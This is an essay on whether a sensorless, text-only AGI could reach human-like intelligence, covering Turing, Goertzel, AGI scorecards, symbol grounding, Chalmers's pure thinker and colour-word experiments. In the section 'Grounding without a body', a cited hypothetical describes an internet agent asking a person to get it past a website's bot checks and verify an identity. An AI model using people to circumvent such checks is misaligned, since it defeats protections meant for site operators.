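# General AI without sensors: whether text is enough for human-like intelligence, and the case for adding perception later

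## What is an AGI without sensors, and when would it count as human-like?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. An AGI without sensors is a hypothetical AGI that runs inside a computer and exchanges only text or graphics with the outside world. It has no camera, microphone, sense of touch or body. "Black-box AGI" is a convenient short name for it, though in AI, "black box" usually means a model whose inner workings nobody can read.

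Suppose a man describes a leaking tap to such a program in a chat window. The program asks whether the water comes from the spout or the base, suggests a worn washer, and draws a diagram of the parts. Its only information about this tap is the man's description. If he confuses the washer with the packing nut, the program cannot look at the tap to check, and he has to do the repair himself.

It is harder to say whether a program like this would be human-like than whether it could exist. Human-like intelligence means competence across the same range and kinds of understanding that a person has, including everyday physical know-how. A program could pass every written plumbing exam and still lack the feel for how far a nut will turn before the thread strips.

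### A ladder of access

"Without sensors" covers several quite different arrangements. The table orders them from least to most contact with the world, and each row adds to the rows above it.

| Access | What it adds to learning | What it adds to acting |
|---|---|---|
| No input or output | Only what the builders stored, and what the program can work out from it | Nothing; nobody outside ever sees a result |
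| Text | People's descriptions, arguments, instructions and corrections | Answers, advice and program code, which a person then has to use |
| Graphics and screens | Layout, diagrams, maps, the look of a software window | Drawings and, with a pointer, clicks and key presses |
| Software tools and networks | Results of its own searches and of experiments in code | Changes to files, messages, purchases, orders to other machines |
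| Recorded images and sound | Shapes, movements and tones that nobody put into words | Pictures and speech of its own |
| Live sensors | What is happening now, in one particular place | Timing: a warning or a reply while it still matters |
| A simulated body | The consequences of its own movements, under physics that a programmer wrote | Practice, with no effect outside the simulation |
| A robot body | Weight, friction, breakage and whatever the simulator left out | Direct changes to physical things |

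A black-box AGI belongs on the second or third row. The order of the rows is only rough, since many systems have software tools but no hearing. The fourth row is also less separate from the physical world than it looks, because a program with an open network connection can watch a public webcam or send commands to somebody else's robot. Anyone who wants a system without sensors therefore has to restrict its connections as well as leave out the camera.

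A graphics window is ambiguous too. Perception here means taking in signals that the world produces, such as light, sound or pressure, rather than someone's description of them. A diagram of a tap is a description, but a photograph of one is recorded light, so a user who attaches a photograph moves the program up to the fifth row, even though it has no camera. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), uses "perception" more broadly. It lists text as a form of perception in its own right, because people can access text only through sight or touch, while a language model receives it directly, as numbered fragments of words. Splitting text this way loses information, as eyesight does, which shows in the trouble models have had with spelling.

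Perception can also enter during training or during use. A model may learn from millions of photographs and then serve users only through text. Another may learn from text alone and receive a camera afterwards. Both count loosely as "AI without senses" at some point, but arguments about one do not carry over to the other. The argument that understanding needs a history of perceiving is about training. A program that has to check whether the stove is still on needs perception during use.

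Sensing and acting can be separated just as easily. A smoke detector with a good classifier senses but can do almost nothing, while a trading program moves large sums of money without physically perceiving anything. Burnell and colleagues classify control of a body, control of a computer and tool use as the generation of actions, so on their account a system without limbs can still act. A body adds a feedback loop between sensing and acting, in which the system moves, senses how the world responds, and adjusts its next movement. Embodiment means having such a body, physical or simulated.

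### Turing's two routes, and Goertzel's middle one

The choice between a machine with senses and one without is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In "Intelligent Machinery", written in 1948 but not published until 1970, Alan Turing imagined replacing every part of a man with machinery. Rodney Brooks, in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, quotes the list of parts: television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and "handling servo-mechanisms". The computer would be immense, so it would control the body from a distance. Turing called this probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but rejected it as too slow and impractical. He added that even the finished machine "would still have no contact with food, sex, sport". He preferred to find out what a "brain" more or less without a body could do, and he named five fields for it: games such as chess and poker,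 the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics.

Turing was less decided in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), which introduced the typed imitation game that became the Turing test. Near the end, he again compared starting a machine on an abstract activity such as chess with giving it good sense organs and teaching it to understand and speak English. He thought people should try both.

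For a long time researchers mostly tried the first route, largely because of the equipment they had. Brooks, a roboticist who has spent his career on the other route, describes in his essay *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* how researchers got a picture into a computer in the early 1960s. They photographed the scene on film, made a print, fixed it to a drum and turned the drum past a single light sensor. In 1963 Larry Roberts showed in his thesis that a program could recover the edges of wooden blocks in a carefully lit scene. Others took this as a reason to skip perception. They typed in where the blocks were and worked on reasoning about them, assuming someone could solve perception later. This "blocks world" remained a standard test bed for decades.

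By 2004, AI researchers were divided over whether intelligence needs a body. *Post-Embodied AI* (Goertzel, 2004) counted Doug Lenat and Jason Hutchens among those who thought it didn't. Lenat's Cyc project was writing out common sense by hand in formal logic, while Hutchens hoped a program could learn what it needed by talking with people. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, by contrast, thought intelligence without a body made about as much sense as cognition without memory. Roboticists such as Brooks and Hugo de Garis also favoured embodiment, and wanted to start with simple robots and work upwards. A few researchers gave their programs bodies in computer game worlds, which were simpler than the real world but avoided the work of building robots.

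Goertzel took a middle position. He argued that general intelligence doesn't require a body, but that a body makes teaching so much easier that attempting an AGI wholly without one would be foolish, because people never put much of their common sense into words. Cyc held over a million hand-written relationships and still fell well short of what a small child knows. It gave 14 separate logical senses of the word "in", but none quite captured what everyone understands by it, because that understanding rests on thousands of remembered cases of things being in other things. The next section covers the symbol grounding problem, which is how words get their connection to things. A body would also give a system practice at planning and at keeping a model of itself. Conversation could convey some tacit knowledge, but he suspected that teaching by conversation alone would be "very, very painfully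 slow". He recommended combining a simulated or physical body, conversation, and as much prepared knowledge as possible, preferably in simple English. In 2008 he argued that neither humanlike language nor a humanlike body was necessary, but that together they looked like the shortest path, because people understood that path reasonably well and could teach a system that followed it.

He did consider the text already on the internet, but saw a circular problem, because extracting common sense from ordinary writing takes real skill with language, which itself requires common sense. This part of the essay has aged worst. Large language models got around the problem by learning to predict enormous amounts of text, without a hand-written stock of common sense to start from. The best scorecard for the purpose is in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). It lists GPT-4, OpenAI's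 2023 model, as unable to perceive images or sound, but gives it full marks for common sense, a category that includes a threshold of 85% on a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning.

Goertzel's forecast about conversation remains largely untested, because developers trained language models on the writing of millions of people instead of teaching them through conversation. That writing is closest to the "prepared knowledge" in his recipe, but in quantities far beyond anything he discussed. His other worry has some support. GPT-4 scored zero on what Hendrycks and colleagues call on-the-spot reasoning, which includes planning and discovering unfamiliar rules. These are close to the abilities Goertzel expected a body to train. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 7 out of 10, but it also takes in images and sound, so we can't tell from this comparison whether text alone would have been enough.

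### Which definition of AGI?

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. It has to find the coffee maker, the coffee, the water and a mug, and work out which buttons to press. A text-only, black-box AGI could not begin this test, though it might write a perfect manual for any coffee maker on sale.

*What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?*, by Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev, includes the same requirement in its definition of AGI. It divides interaction into four areas, verbal and non-verbal in virtual and physical settings, and counts only a robot that can reach its goals in all four as AGI. A chat program works in one of them. *Physical AI* (2026) instead uses a separate term, "physical AGI", for a system that must act effectively across tasks, environments and different bodies, and learn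 new skills without being redesigned for each task. "AGI" on its own can then still be used for systems that do none of this.

The best-known definition that leaves out physical tasks is "Levels of AGI", which Google DeepMind presented in 2023. It grades systems on how well they perform and across how wide a range of tasks. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) calls the exclusion of physical tasks unexplained, since they seem no harder to turn into tests than mental ones, and argues that ranking the mental above the physical is a choice about values. That is a fair point, but making a physical task such as brewing coffee the standard is equally a choice about values.

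Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To try to limit their own discretion over which abilities count, they take the list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of statistical work on intelligence tests. They score ten domains, each worth 10%: general knowledge, mathematics, reading and writing, speed, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing, auditory processing, working memory, long-term memory storage, and long-term memory retrieval. A score of 100% means AGI. They leave out motor skill and touch because they aim to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or actuators.

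A system that scores zero on sight and hearing therefore loses 20 points, which leaves a maximum of 80%. It also loses points in other domains that use pictures and sounds. Only 2 of the 10 points for working memory concern text. Another 4 are for visual material, 2 are for sound, and 2 are for tasks that combine senses, such as remembering which picture went with which word. Losing those 8 points lowers the maximum to 72%. Half of the 4 points for induction depend on puzzles that the system has to see, which lowers it to 70%. Recalling a film two days later and naming objects in a live slideshow are worth a point each, which lowers it to 68%. Whether the system loses roughly 8 more points depends on how strict the examiner is. Those points are for items that involve drawing, pictures, voices or a mouse, such as matching names to faces or picking out the angriest of several voices, and an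 examiner who refused them all would set the maximum at about 60%.

Under this definition, a text-only system cannot be an AGI, but a system without sensors can, because the examiner supplies the pictures and sounds and the system needs no camera or microphone of its own. A system that can process pictures but not sound can score at most about 87%, while one that can process both has no such ceiling. For this test, the relevant distinction is between the second and fifth rows of the ladder, and having a body makes no difference.

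Basing a definition of AGI on an established psychological theory makes it harder to cheat. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes, the theory fixed the list of domains before anyone looked at an AI's results, so a system cannot pass by excelling only at the convenient ones. But researchers still choose which domains to keep. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues drop six physical or sensory domains from the version of the theory it describes, whereas *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) builds a generality score on the same theory and keeps a sensory and motor domain. The same theory can therefore let a system without sensors pass fully or leave it with a permanent gap.

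The averaging is weaker still. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a plain mean lets strength in one domain hide a complete absence in another. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) argues that equal weights treat a lack of memory and a lack of speed as equal losses. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this and advise reporting the whole profile alongside the total. The average can also give missing sight and hearing too much weight. It would cap the score of a person who is both blind and deaf, yet nobody would conclude that such a person lacks general intelligence. A ceiling of 72% means that a system lacks some ordinary human abilities, but it doesn't show whether those abilities are essential to thinking.

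Burnell and colleagues are more flexible on this point. Perception is one of their ten faculties, and motor control comes under another. They write that a system that lags behind people in any of the ten cannot match the generality of human intelligence. But a footnote allows that a system may not need every kind of input to behave intelligently, although each additional one probably helps. They leave touch, smell and the sense of temperature out of the detailed list because their importance is still unclear, though they note that touch and smell could prove very useful to a system that helps with cooking. On this account, a text-only system could be highly intelligent and still not general in the way people are, which seems the most defensible reading of "human-like".

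Flagship models now take images as well as text. On the scorecard of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scores 57% and GPT-4 scores 27%, and at least 12 points of that 30-point gap come from seeing, hearing and holding pictures and sounds in memory. A text-only system is now a limiting case. The nearest examples are some open-weight models (those whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run) that still read and write only text.

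## Does thinking require ever having had senses?

A text-only system loses points on a scorecard because it cannot see or hear. Some critics go much further and hold that such a system could not think at all, whatever it scored. The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, reduces their case to three steps, roughly as follows:

1. Language models have no senses.
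2. Nothing can genuinely think without senses.
3. Therefore, language models do not genuinely think.

If thinking needs senses and language models have none, then they can't think. A defender of language models can count typed text as a sense, or attach a camera. But most of the dispute is about whether thinking needs senses, and philosophers disagreed about that long before computers. Thomas Aquinas held that everything in the intellect came through the senses, and David Hume traced all simple ideas to impressions. Plato and Descartes thought the intellect could work without the senses. Even Aquinas applied his rule only to humans, since he believed that angels think without senses. An AI isn't human either, so a rule about human minds wouldn't settle whether it can think.

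### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every word the learner looks up leads only to more Chinese characters. An adult might still manage it, since codebreakers have done something similar with ancient languages, but those codebreakers already spoke a language and knew a good deal about the world. Harnad thought the task impossible for someone with no first language, and he thought a program that only rearranges symbols is in that position. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how the symbols in such a program could mean something in their own right, and not just to the people who read its output.

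His own solution starts from the senses, and he illustrated it with a zebra. Suppose a system sees many horses. It keeps analog copies of the shapes they cast on its sensors, which let it judge how alike two horses are. A neural network then learns which features separate horses from mules, giraffes and everything else, and links those features to the name "horse". The system learns "stripes" in the same way. It can then understand "zebra" as a horse with stripes, and could recognise a zebra the first time it saw one. In this way, words learned from definitions are grounded through words learned from the senses.

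A system may need to learn only a few words by dealing directly with the things they name. In *Language writ large*, Harnad (2025) describes how he and his colleagues treated a dictionary as a network, linking each defining word to the word it defines, and looked for the smallest set of words from which all the others could be learned through definitions alone. The smallest set had about 1,000 words, and many different sets of that size would work. On this view, a system could learn most of its vocabulary from text if it had first learned one of these sets through direct experience.

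The 1990 argument was about programs like Cyc, which follow explicit rules for handling symbols. A language model works on vectors, which are lists of numbers, and training adjusts them until words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that patterns of word use shape these numbers, so they are not arbitrary in the way a hand-written program's symbols usually are. But the patterns come from text, so the vectors are subject to a new form of the old problem, which the paper calls the vector grounding problem.

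The comparison with a dictionary also understates what a language model learns from. Besides definitions, its training text includes recipes, quarrels, accident reports and complaints about leaking taps, which show the words people use when particular things happen. Although this is still only text, it limits what the words could stand for far more than definitions alone do.

### The octopus and the bear

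In *Climbing towards NLU* (short for natural language understanding), the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) apply the argument to language models. They define meaning as a set of pairs, each linking an expression to a communicative intent, which is whatever the speaker wants to get across. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent paired with it. Intents are about something outside language. A person who asks someone to open a window, for example, wants something to happen to a window. A model that learns only to predict text is given the expressions without the intents, and Bender and Koller argue that no amount of text is enough to work out the intents.

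In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is excellent at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Eventually he gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

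The octopus manages small talk well, because his replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for comments. The octopus has no idea what a coconut is, but he remembers that B used to praise messages that looked like this one, so he praises it too, and A may well be satisfied. Later, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. To help her, the octopus would have to connect the words with actual sticks and an actual bear, and he cannot. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

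"Climbing towards NLU" uses the bear attack to argue that the octopus had never learned what the words meant, even when its replies were convincing. When A accepted its praise for the catapult, she was supplying the meaning herself. The paper also predicts that a system trained only on the form of language will fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Anyone can check that prediction by asking a language model about bears and sticks.

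The prediction has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to questions of this kind, and they rewrote the story so that the islanders might never notice the switch. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, cite a 2025 report by Jones and Bergen that language models had passed the Turing test. That is weaker evidence against the prediction than a sensible answer about the bear, because the original story already assumed the octopus was good at chatting.

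Bender and Koller anticipated the reply that a large enough amount of text might be sufficient. They answered that people constantly think of new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. But it would not need to memorise these pairs if it picked up general regularities from what people write, such as that sharpened sticks pierce things and that a longer stick keeps an animal further away, and combined those regularities when a new question arose.

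Their better defence is that the argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from material that carries more than form, such as reading tests with marked answers or computer code with examples of its expected output. Chatbots are also trained on people's ratings of their answers, so a chatbot that deals sensibly with the bear does not strictly refute the principle. But this defence makes the argument less relevant to AI without sensors, because such a system can receive marked answers, code examples and ratings entirely as text and numbers.

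In the only remaining version of the octopus argument, the octopus answers every question perfectly but means nothing by its answers, a claim that no conversation could test.

### A mind that has never sensed anything

Chalmers argues against the premise that thinking needs senses, which he calls the sense-thought thesis. It holds that anyone who thinks at a given time must have been able to sense then or earlier, so a person who loses all their senses but keeps thinking doesn't refute it. To be fair to the other side, he defines sensing broadly, counting input from outside, sensory experience, or an analog, picture-like form of representation as enough. Bodily senses, such as the feeling of where one's limbs are, also count.

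To refute the thesis, Chalmers needs a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. The closest classic example comes from the philosopher Avicenna (Ibn Sina), who in the eleventh century described a man created fully grown and floating in still air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so they cannot touch. Avicenna was sure that this man would affirm his own existence, though not the existence of his limbs. The man is not quite a pure thinker, since he could see if somebody uncovered his eyes. Helen Keller, who sometimes comes up in this debate, was not one either, because she could touch, smell and taste, and she was not born deaf or blind. Chalmers knows of no human being who lacked every sense from birth, and he thinks it very likely that such a person would never develop the ability to think.

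Chalmers therefore argues from what is possible, starting with a computer that has never had any input. It judges that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Nothing in this description seems contradictory. Chalmers holds that whatever we can conceive of in this way is possible, unless we find reason to reject either the claim that we have conceived of it or the inference that it is possible. One possible case would refute the sense-thought thesis, because the thesis is about every possible thinker.

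The argument that thinking is possible without senses would most likely be defeated by a discovery about what thinking is. People could imagine water without hydrogen until chemists discovered that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen. Researchers might likewise discover that all thinking depends on a process that requires senses. A computer without senses would then be doing something that only resembles thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He doubts that the difference would matter much, since a machine that schminked would in many ways be on a par with a person who thinks. He also examines the theories that might show that thinking depends on senses, and finds each of them too weak.

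Concept empiricism is the view that concepts are partly made of sensory experience or sensory representations. This is plausible for the concept of red. Lawrence Barsalou and Jesse Prinz have defended the view for all human concepts, including mathematical ones, but Chalmers thinks the psychological evidence favours non-sensory representations for abstract subjects such as mathematics. The evidence is also about people, and Barsalou allows that an AI might have concepts with no sensory basis.

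Externalism is the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Hilary Putnam made a strong case for this using the concept of water, and Tyler Burge argued that it can hold for any concept, even that of the number two, when speakers rely on how the people around them use a word. Neither argument rules out that a thinker who relies on nobody else could think that two plus two is four.

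Other theories tie thinking to the body and to movement. Chalmers accepts that some thinking involves the body. He can see why arithmetic might require mental action, such as carrying out a step in a proof, but not why it should require limbs. He takes a similar view of the theory he developed with Andy Clark, that tools such as a notebook can be part of a person's mind. Their argument compares the notebook with processes inside the head, so it assumes that some thinking needs no tools. Each theory looks well supported as an account of some thinking, but it would have to be true of all thinking to rule out a thinker that never had senses.

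The counterexample works against the premise as stated, because the premise is a universal claim and its defenders have not shown that the counterexample is impossible. But a sceptic can deny that the imagined machine thinks at all. On a view like Harnad's, it only prints out proofs, and calling its outputs "judgements" assumes the point in dispute. Chalmers relies on an intuition, and people who don't share it have little reason to change their minds.

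The argument also doesn't explain how a pure thinker could come to exist. Even if thought without senses is possible, predicting text, or any other training method, may not produce it. Chalmers's own guess about a human born without senses shows how different these two questions are. A critic could argue only that no system will learn to think from text alone, without disputing anything in the discussion of angels and floating men. Only evidence about actual systems could settle that claim. Chalmers acknowledges this limit and claims only to have rebutted one argument against thinking in language models.

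### What it could think about, and what it would miss

A pure thinker has no contact with the world, which puts it on the first row of the ladder of access. Chalmers then adds language to get a "pure thinker/talker", which receives and produces text through some direct digital route, without seeing or hearing the words. This is the closest match to a text-only AI, if such an AI can think at all.

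| Subject | Pure thinker | The same thinker with language |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | Within reach | Also results that other people report |
| Itself, thinking, cause, law, truth | Within reach | Also what others say about their own minds |
| Barack Obama, water | At best a description that happens to fit | Can think about them by name |
| "This" and "that" | At most its own thoughts | Also its messages, and things that a speaker has pointed out |
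| Space | Its mathematical structure | Arguably still only a partial grasp |
| Red, pain, loudness | At most an abstract structure | A partial grasp, borrowed from people who know them |
| Walking, dancing, riding a bicycle | Some theory | More theory, but no know-how |

A pure thinker could suppose that something outside it causes its thoughts, and could work out equations that such a world might obey. If it could observe its own thinking, it might even develop a small science of why its thoughts come in the order they do. It might also get a concept of time by noticing that one thought follows another.

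Chalmers explains the lower rows with the philosopher Frank Jackson's character Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black and white room. She can use the word "red" correctly, explain which wavelengths produce it, and say that orange lies between red and yellow. This knowledge is structural, and most people feel that she still learns something when she walks out and sees a tomato. A thinker without senses would be in Mary's position with every colour, sound and pain, and arguably with space as well.

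Leaving the room gives Mary a new concept, but it may not let her answer any question she couldn't answer before. An ordinary person in her place might find some questions about colour easier afterwards. Chalmers suspects that a perfect reasoner would at most answer them faster, because she could already work out the answers from her physical knowledge. If so, a system could lack the full concept of red without any written test revealing it. Experiments are needed to find out how much of the structure of colour and space language models actually learn from text.

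Language makes the biggest difference in the middle of the table. Once people have told the system who Obama is and what he did, it can think about him, much as a newspaper reader can without having met him. If somebody types that a certain person is hungry, the system can use the message to reason about "that person" without ever having perceived them. The gaps in the last three rows remain. In the debate *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, Chalmers (2023) argued that thinking and understanding in general do not need sensory grounding, but some kinds of them do. Human-like intelligence includes those kinds, so a text-only system could think and still fall short of it.

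### Words that refer through other people

Chalmers's claim about Obama depends on an account of how words connect with things. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, develop one for language models. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell out that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same words to someone. Luke is wrong, because Gödel proved this, but he has still said something about the mathematician Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing about anyone.

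Luke has never met Peano, and his one real belief about him is false. His word is still connected to the man because he picked up the name from people who had picked it up from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano himself. Putnam made the same point about water with Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where the stuff in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water", yet their words refer to different liquids. Putnam also observed that people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", because they rely on experts to say which trees those are.

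If a language model trains on the sentence that misled Luke and repeats it, the sceptic says that the model has only the form of the words. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the words it trained on already had a history of use, which fixes what they refer to whether or not the user knows that history. On this account, the octopus might also refer to coconuts. Bender and Koller stress that he could not pick one out from a row of objects, but many people who could not pick out an elm can still refer to elms.

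The ants' tracks have no such history, so it matters whether a language model belongs to the community of speakers or is only a more elaborate kind of ant. Mandelkern and Linzen lean towards membership but leave the matter open. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) challenges them by pointing out that Saul Kripke, one of the founders of this approach, thought that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen had considered a mild form of that requirement. A small child uses names successfully without any theory of reference, so the intention required must be implicit and undemanding. Neither side has shown whether a model has even that much.

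Their last example is Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only through a screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that his words refer to something. The example is persuasive partly because Izzy is human and obviously wants to get out, and a critic would say that neither is true of a language model. If Chalmers is right about people born without senses, Izzy would never have learned to write.

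Reference of this kind also requires little understanding. A model whose words refer to coconuts may understand as little about coconuts as Luke does about Peano. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding: a word's connection to what it stands for, to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to what two speakers have agreed on, and to a store of facts. They think only the first, called referential grounding, determines whether a system's words have meaning of their own. Linking "dog" to a stored image of a dog doesn't provide it, because something still has to make the image about dogs. Harnad made a similar point in 1990, that a stored copy of a horse's shape no more means a horse than the image in a camera does. He thought meaning also required the ability to sort horses from other things and to combine names into statements.

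Adding a camera to a language model therefore does not guarantee meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They think some text-only models achieve it, particularly after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. They argue that this training gives the model the right sort of causal history with the world. The model's contact with the world still depends on the raters, who have seen dogs when the model has not. Coelho Mollo and Millière decline to say whether the models understand anything, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding.

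### Why ungrounded models do so well

The psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy take the opposite view. Chalmers quotes them as saying that word meaning has to rest on perception and action in AI systems as much as in people. If that applies to all words, it has to cover not only "red" but also "two" and "therefore", for which a sensory basis is hardest to find.

Harnad hasn't changed his mind either, though he admits that ChatGPT surprised him. In his 2025 paper, written as a conversation with GPT-4, he compares the model to a dictionary. The people who wrote the dictionary knew what the words stood for, and a reader who knows enough of the words can learn new ones from it, but a dictionary has no understanding of its own. Similarly, he argues, a language model can teach a person what a zebra is without having any grounding itself. It lacks even the indirect grounding that definitions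 can provide, because definitions only help a learner who already knows some of the words in them.

He must then explain why the model's answers are so good, and he offers what he calls hunches. Grounded people wrote the text, so its patterns carry traces of their experience of the world. Definitions are circular, so a system with enough of them can get from any word to any other. He suggests that at a very large scale, the form of statements may come to resemble what they describe. Neural networks also sharpen the boundaries between categories much as human perception does.

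If these hunches are right, they explain how a system without senses could do the same verbal work as one with them, and the claim that it understands nothing loses most of its practical importance. Bender and Koller thought a lack of grounding would eventually show in what a system wrote. Harnad's test for grounding requires a robot to match people in both dealing with objects and talking about them, so no text-only system could take it. He also objects that a language model feels nothing when it produces a sentence, whereas understanding one feels like something to a person. In his debate slides, Chalmers distinguishes behaving as if one understands from experiencing understanding, and suspects that any further question is at some point about words. Only the behaviour matters for the question of what an AI without sensors could do.

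### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan agree with Harnad that intelligence needs grounding, but they don't think that grounding needs a body, whether physical or simulated. For them, a symbol is grounded when something outside the system of symbols gives it a consistent value, with real causes and effects. They define intelligence as having four abilities and ask what each one takes:

- Motivation needs some states to count as better than others. Rearranging symbols cannot supply that ranking, so it has to come from outside.
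- Prediction needs no grounding, as the success of language models at predicting text demonstrates.
- Understanding cause and effect needs interaction, in which the system does something and finds out what changes. The surroundings have to follow consistent rules, but they need not be physical.
- Learning from experience needs a way to tell good results from bad ones and a way to get more of the good ones. Programs that mastered chess and Go had both, without having a body.

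Ma and Narayanan's example is a language model that operates on the internet, where it can write files, run code and build its own tools. A cooperative person gives it the goal of earning a certain amount of money by a deadline. It sells code fixes and small programs, tracks what pays best, and asks the person to transfer funds, verify an identity or get past a website's bot checks. Ma and Narayanan insist that all the ideas must come from the agent, but the example would be cleaner if the agent didn't rely on someone with a body whenever it needed one.

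The argument depends heavily on which abilities count as intelligence. Ma and Narayanan grant that a feel for physical things may require a body, but answer that intelligence does not require such a feel. That is correct under their definition, but their argument then does not cover human-like intelligence, which includes a feel for physical things. They also concede that intelligence will probably arise first in systems with bodies, because a consistent simulated world is so hard to build. This fits poorly with their own example, the internet, which already exists and does not have to be simulated.

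Still, they have found a gap in Harnad's position. He holds that a system must learn its first words by dealing with the things they name, and a digital agent deals with some things directly. If it deletes a file and then tries to open it, the attempt fails, so "file" and "delete" are tied to something other than words. The same could be true of "price", "wait" and "error". It is much less clear that anyone could define "wet", "heavy" or "bear" using only words like these. Harnad's dictionary work suggests that about a thousand well-chosen words would be enough to define the rest, but no one has shown that a thousand words for digital things would be enough.

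## How much about the perceptible world can be learned from words?

A text-only system cannot feel that something is wet or heavy, but people often write about how things feel. They write that the soup burned their tongue, that a jumper itched, or that it took four of them to get the piano upstairs. A language model predicts text better if it has learned the relations behind such sentences. To continue "The suitcase was too heavy, so she took out the ...", it helps to have learned that books weigh more than socks. People rarely state this fact, but many sentences about packing, posting and moving house depend on it.

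The knowledge a model can get from words is structural, like Mary's knowledge of colours before she left her room. It covers how things compare, which things go together, and what usually happens next.

Prediction teaches some relations badly, though. Opposites appear in the same kinds of sentence, so a model can easily end up with similar vectors for "big" and "small". Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, tested this with 349 sets of sensory adjectives, each containing a word, a synonym and an antonym. They checked whether a model's vector for the word was closer to the synonym's vector than to the antonym's, which would happen half the time by chance. BERT, a text-only model that Google released in 2018, did best with 72%, while GPT-2 scored 50%. BERT also rated hummingbirds more likely to be the largest birds in the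 world than the smallest.

People also leave out what everyone can see. A shopper is more likely to mention that the bananas were green than that they were yellow, because readers already expect yellow. A model that only counted colour words near "banana" could wrongly conclude that bananas are usually green. To learn the usual colour, a model has to combine many indirect clues, such as recipes that call for yellow bananas and complaints about ones that never ripened.

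### Five colour words

Suppose a system that has never seen anything has read enough to judge the similarity of any two colours among red, yellow, green, blue and purple. It puts purple near red and blue because people write about reddish and bluish purples, and green near yellow and blue because they write about yellowish and bluish greens. It also puts red near yellow, because people describe orange as a mixture of the two. For simplicity, assume that neighbours always differ by 1 and all other pairs by about 1.6. The only shape that fits all ten differences is a regular pentagon with the words at its corners in the order red, yellow, green, blue, purple.

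A sighted person's five colour experiences relate to each other in the same way as the five words do, and there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to pair the words with the experiences. The similarity judgments eliminate 110 of them, because neighbouring words have to go with neighbouring experiences. The other ten remain because a pentagon looks the same after a fifth of a turn, and also after a flip. One of them pairs "red" with the experience of yellow, "yellow" with the experience of green, and so on around the circle, and it fits every judgment as well as the correct pairing does.

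Real colours are less regular, which makes it easier to match the words to them. A vivid yellow, for example, is much lighter than a vivid blue. If red and purple were a little closer together than the other neighbouring pairs, only two of the ten pairings would still fit, and one more irregularity could leave just the correct one. A sighted person could then work out the meaning of five unfamiliar colour words from the judgments alone. A system without sight could learn how the colours relate to one another, but it still couldn't connect "red" with an experience, because it has no experiences of colour to choose from.

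If the system later got a camera, a few samples would resolve much of the ambiguity. In the regular pentagon, showing it a green card and naming the colour would cut the ten pairings to two, and a second named card would settle all five colours.

### Finding the structure inside a model

In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models a small grid, typed out as text, with examples of what "left" meant in it, and then tested whether the models could use "right" in a similar grid. They did the same with colours, which they wrote as numerical codes. Smaller models struggled, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, could use several words that the examples hadn't covered. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) counts this as evidence that models can generalise concepts from the physical world that they have never perceived. The grids and codes were still text, so the experiment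 shows only that a model can use a few examples to map a structure it already has onto new grid positions or colour codes. That is still encouraging for adding perception later.

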